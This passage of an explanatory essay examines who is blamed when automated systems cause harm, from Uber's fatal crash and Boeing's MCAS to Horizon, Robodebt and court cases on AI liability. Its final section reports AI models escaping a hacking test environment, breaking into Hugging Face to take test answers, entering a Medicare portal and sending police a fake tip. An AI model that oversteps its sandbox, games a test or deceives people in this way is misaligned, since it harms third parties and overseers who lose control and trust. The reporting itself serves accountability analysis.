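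Uber's own records are strong evidence that it could have foreseen such a crash. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, a hazard it hadn't prepared its software for. It had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban in less than a year, yet supervisors rarely checked the in-car cameras. About five months before the crash, it cut each car's crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

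The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause". The contributing factors it listed included Uber's "inadequate safety culture", Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported. Visual Expert, a specialist website, found it highly surprising that the board had accepted so much evidence against Uber and then blamed Vasquez.

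Under its rules, the board does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. But "probable cause" sounds a lot like blame to anyone who doesn't know those rules, and the wording gives people little reason to ask who programmed the one-second delay.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. The county attorney treated the car as a tool, saying that safety must be a driver's first priority "regardless of whatever technology might be available", as quoted in Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023). Uber faced no criminal charges and reportedly settled with Herzberg's family, as FreightWaves' *Uber's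 "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* notes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018, a faulty reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the plane hit the sea. Five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

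MCAS responded to that reading as Boeing had designed it to. The Lion Air pilots did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Boeing had promoted the MAX as so similar to older 737s that pilots wouldn't need expensive simulator training, and it presented MCAS as a background function they didn't need to know about.

After the first crash, Boeing pointed to an existing emergency procedure that the pilots could have followed, and some American commentators blamed poor training abroad. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and that Boeing classed the result as catastrophic. Indonesian investigators found that Lion Air's maintenance and poor coordination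 among the crew also contributed to the crash.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Boeing had told regulators a similar system already worked well on a military tanker plane. But the two versions differed in important ways. For example, the tanker's version, unlike the MAX's, compared two sensors. A component's safety in one machine may be weak evidence that a component with the same name is safe in another.

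In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving regulators. About $1.8 billion of that went to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against the company at the government's request.

### The Post Office's accounting software

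In 1999 the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches. If Horizon showed more cash than a branch actually held, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to pay the difference. It also prosecuted about 700 people for offences such as theft and false accounting, and other authorities prosecuted more.

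The Post Office called its Horizon system "robust". English courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't, and subpostmasters couldn't get the records that might have shown otherwise. To a jury, Horizon was simply a machine that added up the day's sales, so if the sum was right, the person who had handled the money must have taken whatever was missing.

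In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that the original Horizon was not "remotely robust". Bugs could create false shortfalls, and Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. By design, the screen gave subpostmasters no way to dispute a shortfall. To start a new accounting period, they had to accept the figure and either pay it or let the Post Office treat it as a debt. Some signed accounts they believed were wrong, and prosecutors then charged them with false accounting.

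In July 2025, the first volume of a public inquiry's report found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make mistakes, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The inquiry also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Parliament had overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024, and by mid-2025 victims had received more than £1 billion in compensation, mainly from public money. Fujitsu had acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute.

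Subpostmasters lost their savings and their freedom because the software had errors and people at the Post Office had decided to treat its output as proof.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, that compared the incomes people had reported while receiving benefits with their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, such as a year. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period.

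Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Her A$26,000 in pay, averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had earned nothing. The agency asked her to explain the difference, and if she couldn't find her old payslips, it demanded money back. Its staff used to get such records from employers, and under the new scheme the agency saved money largely by leaving that work to the people it accused.

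The system did the division correctly, and no component malfunctioned. Ministers presented the scheme as a way to recover overpayments by matching data, and one warned that people who owed money might end up in prison. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way was not consistent with the law. The government conceded this in court in 2019. By then it had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

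In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the automated welfare debt scheme Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission traced the scheme to named ministers and officials rather than blaming a computer for the harm, and referred some of them to other authorities. The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2020 settlement, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

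### Was the Uber driver a moral crumple zone?

Kroll and colleagues call Vasquez a moral crumple zone. Elish had discussed the crash in the same terms before the NTSB's final report, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at the screen that monitored the car. The NTSB found that she had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, though she knew that Uber banned phones. She spent about a third of the time looking down, and glanced at her phone 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

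Vasquez therefore had the control and knowledge that blame requires, at least for failing to watch the road. Her best defence is that people are bad at supervising machines that seldom fail. She had completed the same route 73 times without a crash, and the NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. This tendency gave Uber good reason to expect distracted drivers, but it excuses Vasquez less, because starting a television show is a decision, unlike a lapse of attention after an hour of staring at an empty road.

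But her guilt does not make Uber innocent. The trouble with the outcome was that the criminal case ended with her, although people at Uber had also made decisions without which Herzberg might have lived. In other cases, the people who took the blame had much less control:

| Who took the blame | What they could have done | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Left the emergency pumps on | The level of the cooling water |
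| Air France 447 pilots | Lowered the nose and kept it down | What the other pilot was doing with the controls |
| Uber's safety driver | Watched the road and braked | That the software had predicted a collision, until 0.2 seconds before it |
| Lion Air pilots | Used the emergency procedure | That MCAS existed |
| Subpostmasters | Nothing that would have stopped a software error | The records that would have revealed the error |
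| People accused under Robodebt | Found old payslips, if they still had them | Often, how the agency had calculated the debt |

The idea of a crumple zone fits the subpostmasters best and Vasquez least. People accused under Robodebt weren't even operating the system. The idea is useful as a reminder to look beyond the nearest person, but someone still has to check what that person knew and could have done.

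Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. It displayed an error suggesting it had delivered no dose, so technicians gave another. Elish thinks the technicians escaped blame partly because they had no way to see the fault, and partly because investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer's software by the time the public heard about it. A *New York Times* headline attributed one fatal dose to a "Computer Mistake", which was fair to the technicians but left out the people who had written and tested the software.

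### Looking for causes instead of culprits

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-wrote the best-known study of the Therac-25, argues that accidents result from inadequate control across a whole organisation, and that people are mistaken when they expect the cause to be a broken part or a careless person. Engineers call this view *system safety*. Control includes management, training and regulation as well as brakes and software. The people in charge at each level need an accurate picture of what is happening below them, feedback to keep that picture up to date, and the power to act on it.

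The NTSB's findings about Uber show failures at every level:

- The driver had to step in during emergencies, but the software gave her no alert when it first predicted a collision.
- Supervisors were responsible for the drivers but rarely watched the recordings.
- Managers had no safety department and no formal safety plan, so nobody's main job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.
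- Arizona allowed the tests without asking Uber to apply for permission or explain how it would manage those risks.

Punishing Vasquez did not fix any of these problems. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that detect when a driver looks away, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

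System safety also undermines the common process description that a system "performed as designed". Kroll and colleagues explain that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how the components interact. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash, which a system-safety engineer would take as a reason to examine the specification more closely.

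Leveson has called blame the enemy of safety. Employees who expect punishment hide their mistakes, and investigators who have found a culprit tend to stop looking for other causes. Kroll and colleagues praise organisations that learn from failures and improve the system instead of treating blame as the main remedy.

The danger is that nobody is held responsible. A "safety culture" can't apologise or stand trial, and when an accident has many causes, each person responsible for one can point to the others. In 2023, for example, a court found errors at both Airbus and Air France but acquitted them because it couldn't link those errors to the crash with enough certainty. An appeals court did make that link, 17 years after the deaths, but could fine each company only €225,000, which Insurance Journal equates to a few minutes of revenue.

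A policy of not blaming anyone also makes more sense for a pilot who promptly reports an honest mistake, which others can learn from, than for managers who kept defending Horizon's figures while subpostmasters went to prison. Leveson's approach would help explain how the Post Office came to ignore evidence of errors, but the people who ignored that evidence also owed the prosecuted subpostmasters an answer.

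An investigation can examine the whole system and still identify who decided what if organisations settle in advance who answers for each decision. According to Kroll and colleagues, organisations with strong safety records share responsibility for safety widely but make it clear who is accountable for each decision. Uber could have required one named manager to approve the one-second delay and record why it was safe to rely on a lone driver.

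### What AI developers have not learned

The title of *Unsafe at any AUC* refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), in which Ralph Nader criticised carmakers for treating crashes as the fault of reckless drivers. AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of how well a model tells two groups apart. For a program that predicts which patients will need intensive care, AUC is the chance that a random patient who will need that care scores higher than a random patient who won't. The triage program in the hospital case would have the same AUC whether the hospital had one nurse on duty or two, although a second nurse might have saved the man's life.

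Kroll and colleagues think AI developers often make this mistake by treating safety as a property of the model, which they can test with benchmarks or improve with filters, and neglecting the people and institutions that will use it. The paper lists six lessons from earlier disasters that the industry has not learned. One is that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. The others are not to underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news or pass responsibility down to operators.

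Its examples of suppressed bad news include Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. Another example is Meta, where the chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News".

The warning about passing responsibility down applies most directly to designers. Companies often respond to concerns about an AI system by promising that a person will check its output. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful combination of drugs. People then blame the nurse who failed to catch the mistake, even if the tool hid the information she needed. Factory owners once blamed injured workers in much the same way. By 1915, safety engineers were recommending machines that would not run until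 the worker had taken the necessary precaution. Similarly, Elish reports that Google abandoned designs for self-driving cars that hand control to a person in difficult moments, because it couldn't find a reasonable way to make the handover work.

Case studies of disasters can't show how much each of these faults raises the risk, because they leave out the many companies that rush their work and dislike bad news without causing a catastrophe. The lessons are more convincing as explanations of how known accidents happened than as predictions about any particular AI company.

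Kroll and colleagues also reject discussion of disasters caused by hypothetical future AI, arguing that it distracts from the systems people use now. Their own example of Three Mile Island counts against this, because planners there had considered the combined failure of several safety systems too unlikely to prepare for. An engineer who learned from that would also consider accidents that have not happened yet.

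Their most practical advice is to employ critics to imagine how a system could fail, and to give them independence, information and influence over decisions. In experiments on teams, an official devil's advocate had little effect when everyone knew the dissent was an exercise. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but they couldn't stop the launch. After the crash in Tempe, Uber began letting any employee in its self-driving division ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern, but whether this prevents another death depends on how managers respond.

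## How courts have treated the claim that a system is neutral or acts on its own

The NTSB could explain why Uber's test car hit Elaine Herzberg, but it couldn't order anyone to pay her family, as a court can. Companies defending themselves in court have called their systems neutral tools, independent actors, mere assistants and products that a user abused.

Many of these rulings don't decide who was responsible. A company usually begins by asking the judge to dismiss the suit. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would make the company liable. If they would, the case proceeds with the claims still unproven, and many cases settle before a court decides whether they are true.

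### "It is a neutral tool"

American internet companies have a legal reason to call their systems neutral. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects a website from most lawsuits over material that other people post on it, but not over material that the company helped create or develop.

Roommates.com matches people who want to share a home. To join, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and the site used the answers to decide which listings to show. Fair-housing groups sued it for discrimination, and the site claimed immunity under Section 230. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, granted immunity only for an open-ended "Additional Comments" box. Roommates.com had written the other questions, made everyone answer them and built its search around the answers. The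 judges contrasted this with an ordinary search engine, which does nothing to encourage discrimination when someone types "white roommate".

The site lost its immunity but still won the case in the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com* (2012). The judges thought the site's matching would clearly break the housing laws if those laws covered roommates. But they decided that the laws stopped "at the front door", because choosing whom to live with is too private for the government to regulate. Since users could lawfully choose roommates by sex, the site could lawfully help them do it.

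The neutral-tool argument did better in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a man acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding the attack. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting on their platforms, and that their algorithms recommended ISIS material to people likely to be interested in it. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous court that the algorithms "appear agnostic as to the nature of the content" (Carrier Management, 2023). The court ruled that the family had no valid claim, so it never went to trial.

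Thomas's phrase is a process description, and Lawfare connected it to the idea that platforms resemble common carriers, businesses such as phone companies that must serve everyone. But the ruling depended less on the phrase than it might seem, because the companies were liable only if they had knowingly given substantial help to the attack. The family didn't claim that ISIS had planned the attack on the platforms or that the companies had given ISIS special treatment. The court thought the companies were no more to blame than someone who delivers mail that happens to help a criminal.

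The court didn't decide whether Section 230 protects recommendations, as EPIC's *Supreme Court Avoids Major Section 230 Ruling* (2023) explained. It also didn't consider whether the companies had designed their platforms carelessly. An algorithm that promotes whatever people will watch may be agnostic about content, but someone still chose that goal for it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion on the understanding that it was "narrow in important respects", as the law firm Akerman noted.

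A year later, in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), the Third Circuit treated an algorithm's choices as the company's own. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after copying a dangerous "challenge" in a video that TikTok had recommended to her. Her mother alleges that TikTok knew other children had died in the same way. TikTok claimed immunity under Section 230 because a user had made the video. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. The algorithm had picked the video using factors such as age, and Nylah hadn't searched for it. If she had, the judges added, TikTok might have been more like a "repository" of other people's videos. They sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether TikTok was liable.

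The judges took this reasoning from a recent Supreme Court case in which platforms had sought free-speech protection for the feeds they curate. They also quoted a complaint by Thomas, who wrote the "agnostic" opinion, that platforms claim full responsibility for their sites when it brings them constitutional rights and disclaim it when they are sued. The complaint is fair, but deciding whether a feed counts as speech does little to settle whether its designers were careless. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agrees with the result on the claims about TikTok's design but not with the court's reasoning. Goldman, in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, rejects both the reasoning and the result, and warns against holding "the wrong entities" liable.

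Describing a feed as neutral can hurt the company that runs it. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block a state law on addictive feeds for minors. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judge held that a personalised feed isn't free speech because it is a "mirror" of the user's own interests.

Plaintiffs in the 2026 trials over social media addiction focused on how companies had designed their platforms. In the first to reach a jury, a young woman known as K.G.M. alleged that several companies had built their platforms to addict young people. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial (Bloomberg Government, *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial*, 2026). In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming her, a day after a New Mexico jury had found against Meta (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake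 for Big Tech'*, 2026). Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month's revenue, to settle claims by 47 states and end a trial in Oakland. It also promised changes to children's accounts, including a hard cap on daily use, no push notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). No court ruled on the states' claims, but Meta could hardly have promised these changes if the platform were a process that ran outside its control.

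Courts can also penalise a misleading description directly. In September a Texas judge ruled that TikTok had broken state law by misleading consumers about its content moderation and its "restricted mode", according to Law360's *Texas Judge Finds TikTok Let Minors See Harmful Content*.

### "It answers for itself" and "it only assists"

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at once and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was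 a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

In 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812. As the law firm FKKS explains, the tribunal held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. The tribunal's finding of liability doesn't bind other courts. Describing the chatbot as an agent wouldn't have helped Air Canada even if the tribunal had accepted that description, because the airline would normally have been responsible if a human employee had given Moffatt the same advice.

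In *Mobley v. Workday*, Workday made the opposite argument, that it only supplied a tool and the employers made the hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, had sued the company for discrimination after he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screened applicants using its software and was rejected every time. US discrimination law covers employers and their "agents", meaning those to whom employers hand over part of their role.

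In 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley's claims proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Mobley alleged that the company's software recommended some candidates and rejected others. The judge thought software that did this would be taking part in hiring decisions, not just applying an employer's criteria by rote. The legal agent is the company, because a program can't be sued. In 2025 the judge also let Mobley pursue his age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40, but no court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

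The ruling could close a gap in liability. Suppose a vendor secretly wrote its software to reject graduates of historically Black universities. The employers using it wouldn't know, and the vendor isn't an employer. Unless the vendor counted as their agent, a claim like Mobley's might not reach anyone who had intended the discrimination. The case also shows that presenting software as more active can increase its designer's legal risk. Workday would face less risk if its program only sorted applicants by criteria that each employer had entered.

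Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, logs in to a user's Amazon account at the user's request and buys things. In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop temporarily, reasoning that Comet had the user's permission but not Amazon's. FKKS points out that this approach would let a platform veto any AI agent its customers wanted to use. The court found only that Amazon will probably win, so the order doesn't settle liability, and the case has gone to the Ninth Circuit.

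The argument that a system only assists its user has been most expensive for Tesla. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using the company's Autopilot system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee alone, saying that he had overridden the system's speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator and that Autopilot was there to assist an attentive driver. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

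In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury found both sides partly right in August 2025. It assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, and put the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share of that was about $43 million:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter serious misconduct, so Tesla owed about $243 million in all. McGee had settled with the victims separately. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

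Unlike the criminal case over Uber's crash, this one assigned fault to the company as well as the driver. McGee's conduct was a good reason to give him the larger share of the fault, but it didn't answer the complaint against Tesla, which could have restricted where Autopilot worked. The percentages also measure only part of what a jury thinks of a defendant. The jury assigned Tesla half as much fault as McGee, yet most of the money Tesla owed was punitive damages for its own conduct.

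### "The user misused it"

The misuse argument is especially hard to assess when a user dies by suicide. Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own decision, which breaks the causal link between someone else's carelessness and the death. They make exceptions, for example where the defendant had a special duty to prevent the suicide, as a hospital may have towards a patient.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The company's main defence was that users have a free speech right to receive what its chatbots write. In May 2025 a federal judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She let most of the claims proceed, including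 the claim that the app was a defective product. That claim concerned design flaws, such as inadequate age checks, rather than the ideas the characters expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so *Garcia v. Character Technologies* never reached a verdict on who was responsible.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI answered in court that his death resulted at least partly from his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. It pointed out that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

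If those claims are true, they matter, especially the last one. But terms of use are weak evidence that a company couldn't have expected what happened. OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT, and a rule against it does little if nobody checks ages. The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. If that is true, OpenAI had both a warning and the means to act on it, as Rytr did when its records showed customers generating thousands of reviews. No court has yet tested either side's account in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

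Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to FKKS, Florida alleges that ChatGPT is addictive and unreliable and lacks meaningful safeguards, especially for children. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. No court has yet ruled on whether the states are right.

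A company can blame misuse more easily when one family sues than when a state does. It can examine a single teenager's messages and blame his choices, but a state can point to what happens to many users, most of whom use the product in the ordinary way. The eight states are also suing over what OpenAI told the public, and users don't misuse a product by believing the company's assurances.

### "The software decided"

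The US Constitution's guarantee of due process generally requires a public agency to tell people why it is cutting their benefits and to let them object. An agency that can say only that its software made the decision hasn't given them a reason. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) collects cases in which agencies could give no other explanation.

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Officials expected it to be cheaper and to avoid favouritism. Among the people who sued, care fell by an average of 43 percent. The algorithm recorded a man whose foot had been amputated as having no foot problems and therefore needing less help. It also gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same care as someone with quadriplegia alone.

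Officials admitted they didn't know how the system worked. At trial, the claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked the algorithm's author to work through one woman's case by hand, and the author found the system had made a mistake. A federal judge barred the state from automating these decisions until it could explain them. A state judge later ordered the state to stop using the algorithm because it had never told the public that a computer would replace the nurses' judgment. When the state tried to get around that order with an "emergency" rule, the judge held it in contempt.

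Idaho's health agency built its own tool to set disabled people's care budgets. When the tool cut some of those budgets, the agency refused to explain why, saying the formula was a "trade secret". More than 18 percent of the records the tool was based on were incomplete or unbelievable, and the agency had known that up to 15 percent of recipients would get too little money. When lawyers questioned the employees who had built the tool, each blamed someone else. One lawyer said "everybody was pointing around in a circle". The court ruled that the agency had violated due process and told it to test the tool regularly and give people a proper way to appeal.

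Houston's school district used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test scores, and pushed out many who scored badly. The teachers claimed this violated due process because they couldn't check their own scores. The judge refused to throw out that claim before trial, and the district settled. Calo and Citron describe the court as finding a violation, but it only allowed the claim to proceed. The judge also noted that one teacher's wrong score could alter every other teacher's, and that algorithms are "human creations".

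Michigan's unemployment agency planned to cut about 400 jobs when it introduced a system called MiDAS in 2013. Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged people's earnings, in this case over three months, and treated any week with no reported income as a sign of fraud. It accused at least 34,000 people in two years and imposed penalties of four times the amount in question. The agency later reviewed the cases and reversed 64 percent of them. It agreed in a settlement to stop collecting the money during the review, and the state later paid $20 million to settle another suit.

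In all four places, pointing to the software weakened the agency's position. Calo and Citron argue that legislatures give agencies power because they have expertise and can deal with individual cases, so an agency that can't explain its own decisions has given up the reason for having that power. This pressure applies only to governments, since a private company usually has no constitutional duty to explain why it rejected a job applicant. Most of the remedies were orders to stop, explain or refund, which protected the people affected but didn't establish which official should have caught the errors.

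### The questions courts ask

| Case | Where it stands | Has a court or jury decided liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Roommates.com | Judgment for the site, 2012 | Yes, not liable |
| Taamneh v. the platforms | No valid claim, 2023 | Yes, not liable for aiding the attack |
| Anderson v. TikTok | Allowed to proceed, 2024 | No |
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube | Verdict for K.G.M., 2026; Meta has appealed | Yes, liable |
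| The states v. Meta | Settled, 2026 | No |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Airline ordered to pay, 2024 | Yes, liable |
| Mobley v. Workday | Allowed to proceed, 2024 | No |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Temporary order, 2026 | No |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Verdict upheld by the trial judge, 2026 | Yes, 33 percent at fault |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Allowed to proceed, then settled | No |
| Raine and the states v. OpenAI | Pending | No |
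| Arkansas and Idaho care cuts | Orders against the agencies | Yes, unlawful |
| Houston teachers | Allowed to proceed, then settled | No |
| Michigan fraud findings | Settled | No |

When a defendant claims that a system is neutral or acts on its own, courts usually ask who designed the feature that caused the harm, who controlled it at the time, and who knew or should have known what it might do. The answers can differ between features of one product, as they did for the questionnaire and the comment box on Roommates.com.

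How much a company must have known depends on what the plaintiff accuses it of. A company is liable for aiding a terrorist attack only if it knowingly helped with the attack, which the families in *Taamneh* couldn't show. In a negligence case, it is enough that the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, even if no one there wanted a child to be hurt. This helps explain why recent plaintiffs have sued over careless design.

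If the family of the man with sepsis sued, a judge would therefore care little whether the software company called its triage program a calculator or a colleague. The family's lawyers would ask for the emails in which engineers chose the 5 percent figure, the contract showing whether the hospital could change it, and any study of patients who deteriorated after a "low risk" rating. The brochure could also matter, mainly as evidence of what the company had led the nurse to expect.

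## How legislators and regulators have responded to AI agents that cause harm

Courts can rule only on disputes that someone brings to them, often years after the harm. In 2026, agents run by AI companies broke into other organisations' computer systems, and governments began asking whether anyone was responsible for the break-ins under existing law.

### What the agents did and what OpenAI had set up

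In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack. The models got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took solutions to the test problems from a database there, and also got into four accounts on other services.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in under the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which leaves out whose models had caused it. The text is franker, but its language for what the models did differs from its language for what the company had decided:

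| What OpenAI wrote about the models | What it wrote about its own choices |
|---|---|
| They were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". | The test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". |
| They "inferred" that Hugging Face might hold the answers. | The models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". |
| They went "to extreme lengths" for a narrow goal. | Safeguards "were intentionally not enabled". |

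The statements about the models could describe a student cheating in an exam, while those about OpenAI's choices leave out who lowered the refusals or left the safeguards off. Elsewhere in the disclosure, OpenAI does write "we" and explains its choices. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, and the filters it uses in public products would have interfered. The two columns together give a fair account of the event, but a reader who stops at "hyperfocused" might think the models had simply escaped.

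OpenAI was slower to disclose an earlier intrusion. On 18 June, one of its models was researching healthcare costs when it reached non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compares OpenAI's account with the Australian government's. OpenAI said the model had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called it a "hack" and said the model had also written files to a government server. Investigators were still checking that claim in September. Neither side had evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The word "accessed" makes the event sound routine. "Hack" can also mislead, because the site exists to let anonymous visitors download data and nobody had asked the model to break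 in.

OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August while reviewing records of earlier training and tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It told the Australian government on 10 September in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. OpenAI later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. After reading the email, the agency that received it took four days to alert the country's cyber-security service and eleven to contact OpenAI for details. People were responsible for these delays, even if the model acted without instructions.

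*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, breached other organisations during tests. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing.

### A tool description used against the toolmaker

On 25 September, at a Reuters event in Texas, an interviewer asked FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in the Rytr case, about the Medicare breach. Ferguson replied that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, quotes him rejecting the idea that agents "break loose" or have "wills and desires of their own". He said that companies had announced that their agents had escaped, but that the audit trails, which record what an agent was told and what it did, showed that the agents "were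 instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

Ferguson held AI companies responsible by describing AI as a tool, although that description usually directs attention to the user. This was consistent because OpenAI was both maker and user when it ran its own tests. But if a customer tells an agent to do something harmful, the hammer comparison implies that the customer is responsible. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, draws this conclusion and warns businesses that the person who gave the instruction is often on their own staff. An AI company could therefore quote Ferguson in its defence when a customer's agent causes harm.

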